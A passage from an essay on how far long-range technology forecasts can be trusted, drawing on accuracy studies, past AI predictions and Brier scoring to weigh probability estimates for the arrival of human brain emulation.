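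*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter timing test. A forecast passed if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of its time horizon, which is six years either way for a 20-year forecast. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Events were equally likely to come earlier or later than predicted.

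Even a sensible forecaster would often fail this test. Sandberg's median of 2064 was 50 years away when he published it, so to pass, emulation would have to arrive between 2049 and 2079. His own distribution gives that only about an even chance, if emulation arrives at all. A low pass rate is therefore a reason to distrust single dates more than wide ranges.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, checked 100 forecasts made by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967. Fewer than half had come true by 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright suspected that steady trends in computing explained the difference. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those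 with physical effects.

For emulation, this suggests trusting forecasts of computing more than forecasts of scanning, and trusting forecasts of modelling least, because modelling has no long trend to extend. The probability of a sudden arrival depends most on modelling.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined all three studies for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Few of the old forecasts included a confidence level, and many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". He also usually couldn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the past trend, to find out how hard the questions had been.

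### Forecasts of AI, then and now

In 2014 Sandberg wrote that predictions about AI had not been very successful, citing a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They had collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and of earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

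More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, although many readers took such findings as a warning against optimism. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

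Some of the errors were huge. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of reaching the survey's milestone by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September 2026. He blames his early misses largely on often placing his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it.

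Some forecasts were accurate. Todd and most others correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment or GDP by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 points too low.

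These results are a weak guide to emulation. The questions covered only a year or two, and they weren't dozens of independent tests, because many of the misses had the same cause, faster progress in AI generally. AI companies could also speed up their work by buying more chips, but more chips would not speed up the growth of the mice used in emulation research. The results still matter for emulation forecasts that assume AI will do much of the research. If such a forecast puts AI progress too late, its date for emulation is probably too late as well.

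### What one event can teach

A good forecaster has to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and also has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Calibration alone doesn't prove skill because, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look perfectly calibrated by giving every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

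The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used this score to judge forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. On which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists were better at telling the likely countries from the unlikely ones. On changes to national borders, specialists did no better than the other forecasters (0.097 and 0.092).

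The samples were small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects with known warning signs, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Their results show that some 25-year forecasts are informative, but that expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee an informative forecast. They could measure this because they had dozens of countries and borders to score.

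The first human emulation will happen at most once, so even after waiting perhaps 50 years for the result, an observer would learn very little about which forecaster to believe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 33% chance that it arrives suddenly, another gives 48%, and the observer initially considers them equally reliable. If it does arrive suddenly, the observer should be 59% confident that the second had the better forecast (0.48/(0.48 + 0.33)). If it doesn't, the observer should be 56% confident that the first did. It would take about 40 similar events before the difference between 33% and 48% clearly exceeded the effect of luck.

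Forecasters can at least check that their answers are consistent without waiting to see when emulation arrives. Someone who gives emulation a steady 2% chance of arriving in each year it has not yet arrived should give it a 64% chance of arriving within 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An answer of 20% over 50 years would be inconsistent with that yearly figure. People often underestimate how quickly such chances add up.

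### Is the number falsely precise?

This example supports the case against giving a number. The 33.2% figure comes from three guesses and three shares from a simulation that was itself built largely on guesses. Plausible changes to the inputs moved it to anywhere from 4% to 74%. Someone who reads only the headline figure may think researchers measured it. Some critics go further and argue that long-range forecasting is impossible because small disturbances grow so much over time.

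Refusing to give a number also has a drawback, because vague words conceal disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Likewise, if two people agree that a sudden emulation is "quite possible", one could mean 5% and the other 60%.

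An open calculation also shows its assumptions and can be updated as evidence arrives. Sandberg defends his simulation on these grounds. If laboratories have complete scans of mouse brains and more than enough computing power by 2045, yet no mouse emulation works, a forecaster might raise the chance that modelling will be the last requirement met for human emulation from 35% to 60%. The final probability would then rise from 33% to 51%, and readers could trace the rise to that changed assumption. Someone who had only called a sudden arrival "quite possible" in 2026 could use the same words in 2045 without noticing that the evidence had changed.

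This is a good reason to show the calculation, but not to report the result to a decimal place. An honest summary would be "about a third, though I could defend anything from 4% to 74%". Showing the inputs also matters, because readers can't see the assumptions behind a bare 33% any more than those behind a vague phrase.

How precise the probability needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a government could pay for a plan that is worth $100 million today if emulation arrives suddenly and nothing otherwise. If the plan costs $10 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance exceeds 10%. The two versions of the simulation give a 27% and a 23% chance that emulation both arrives and does so suddenly, so the plan is worth buying under either. If the plan costs $25 million, the threshold rises to 25% and the two versions lead to opposite decisions. The government would then do better to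 spend some of the money on finding out how hard the modelling is.
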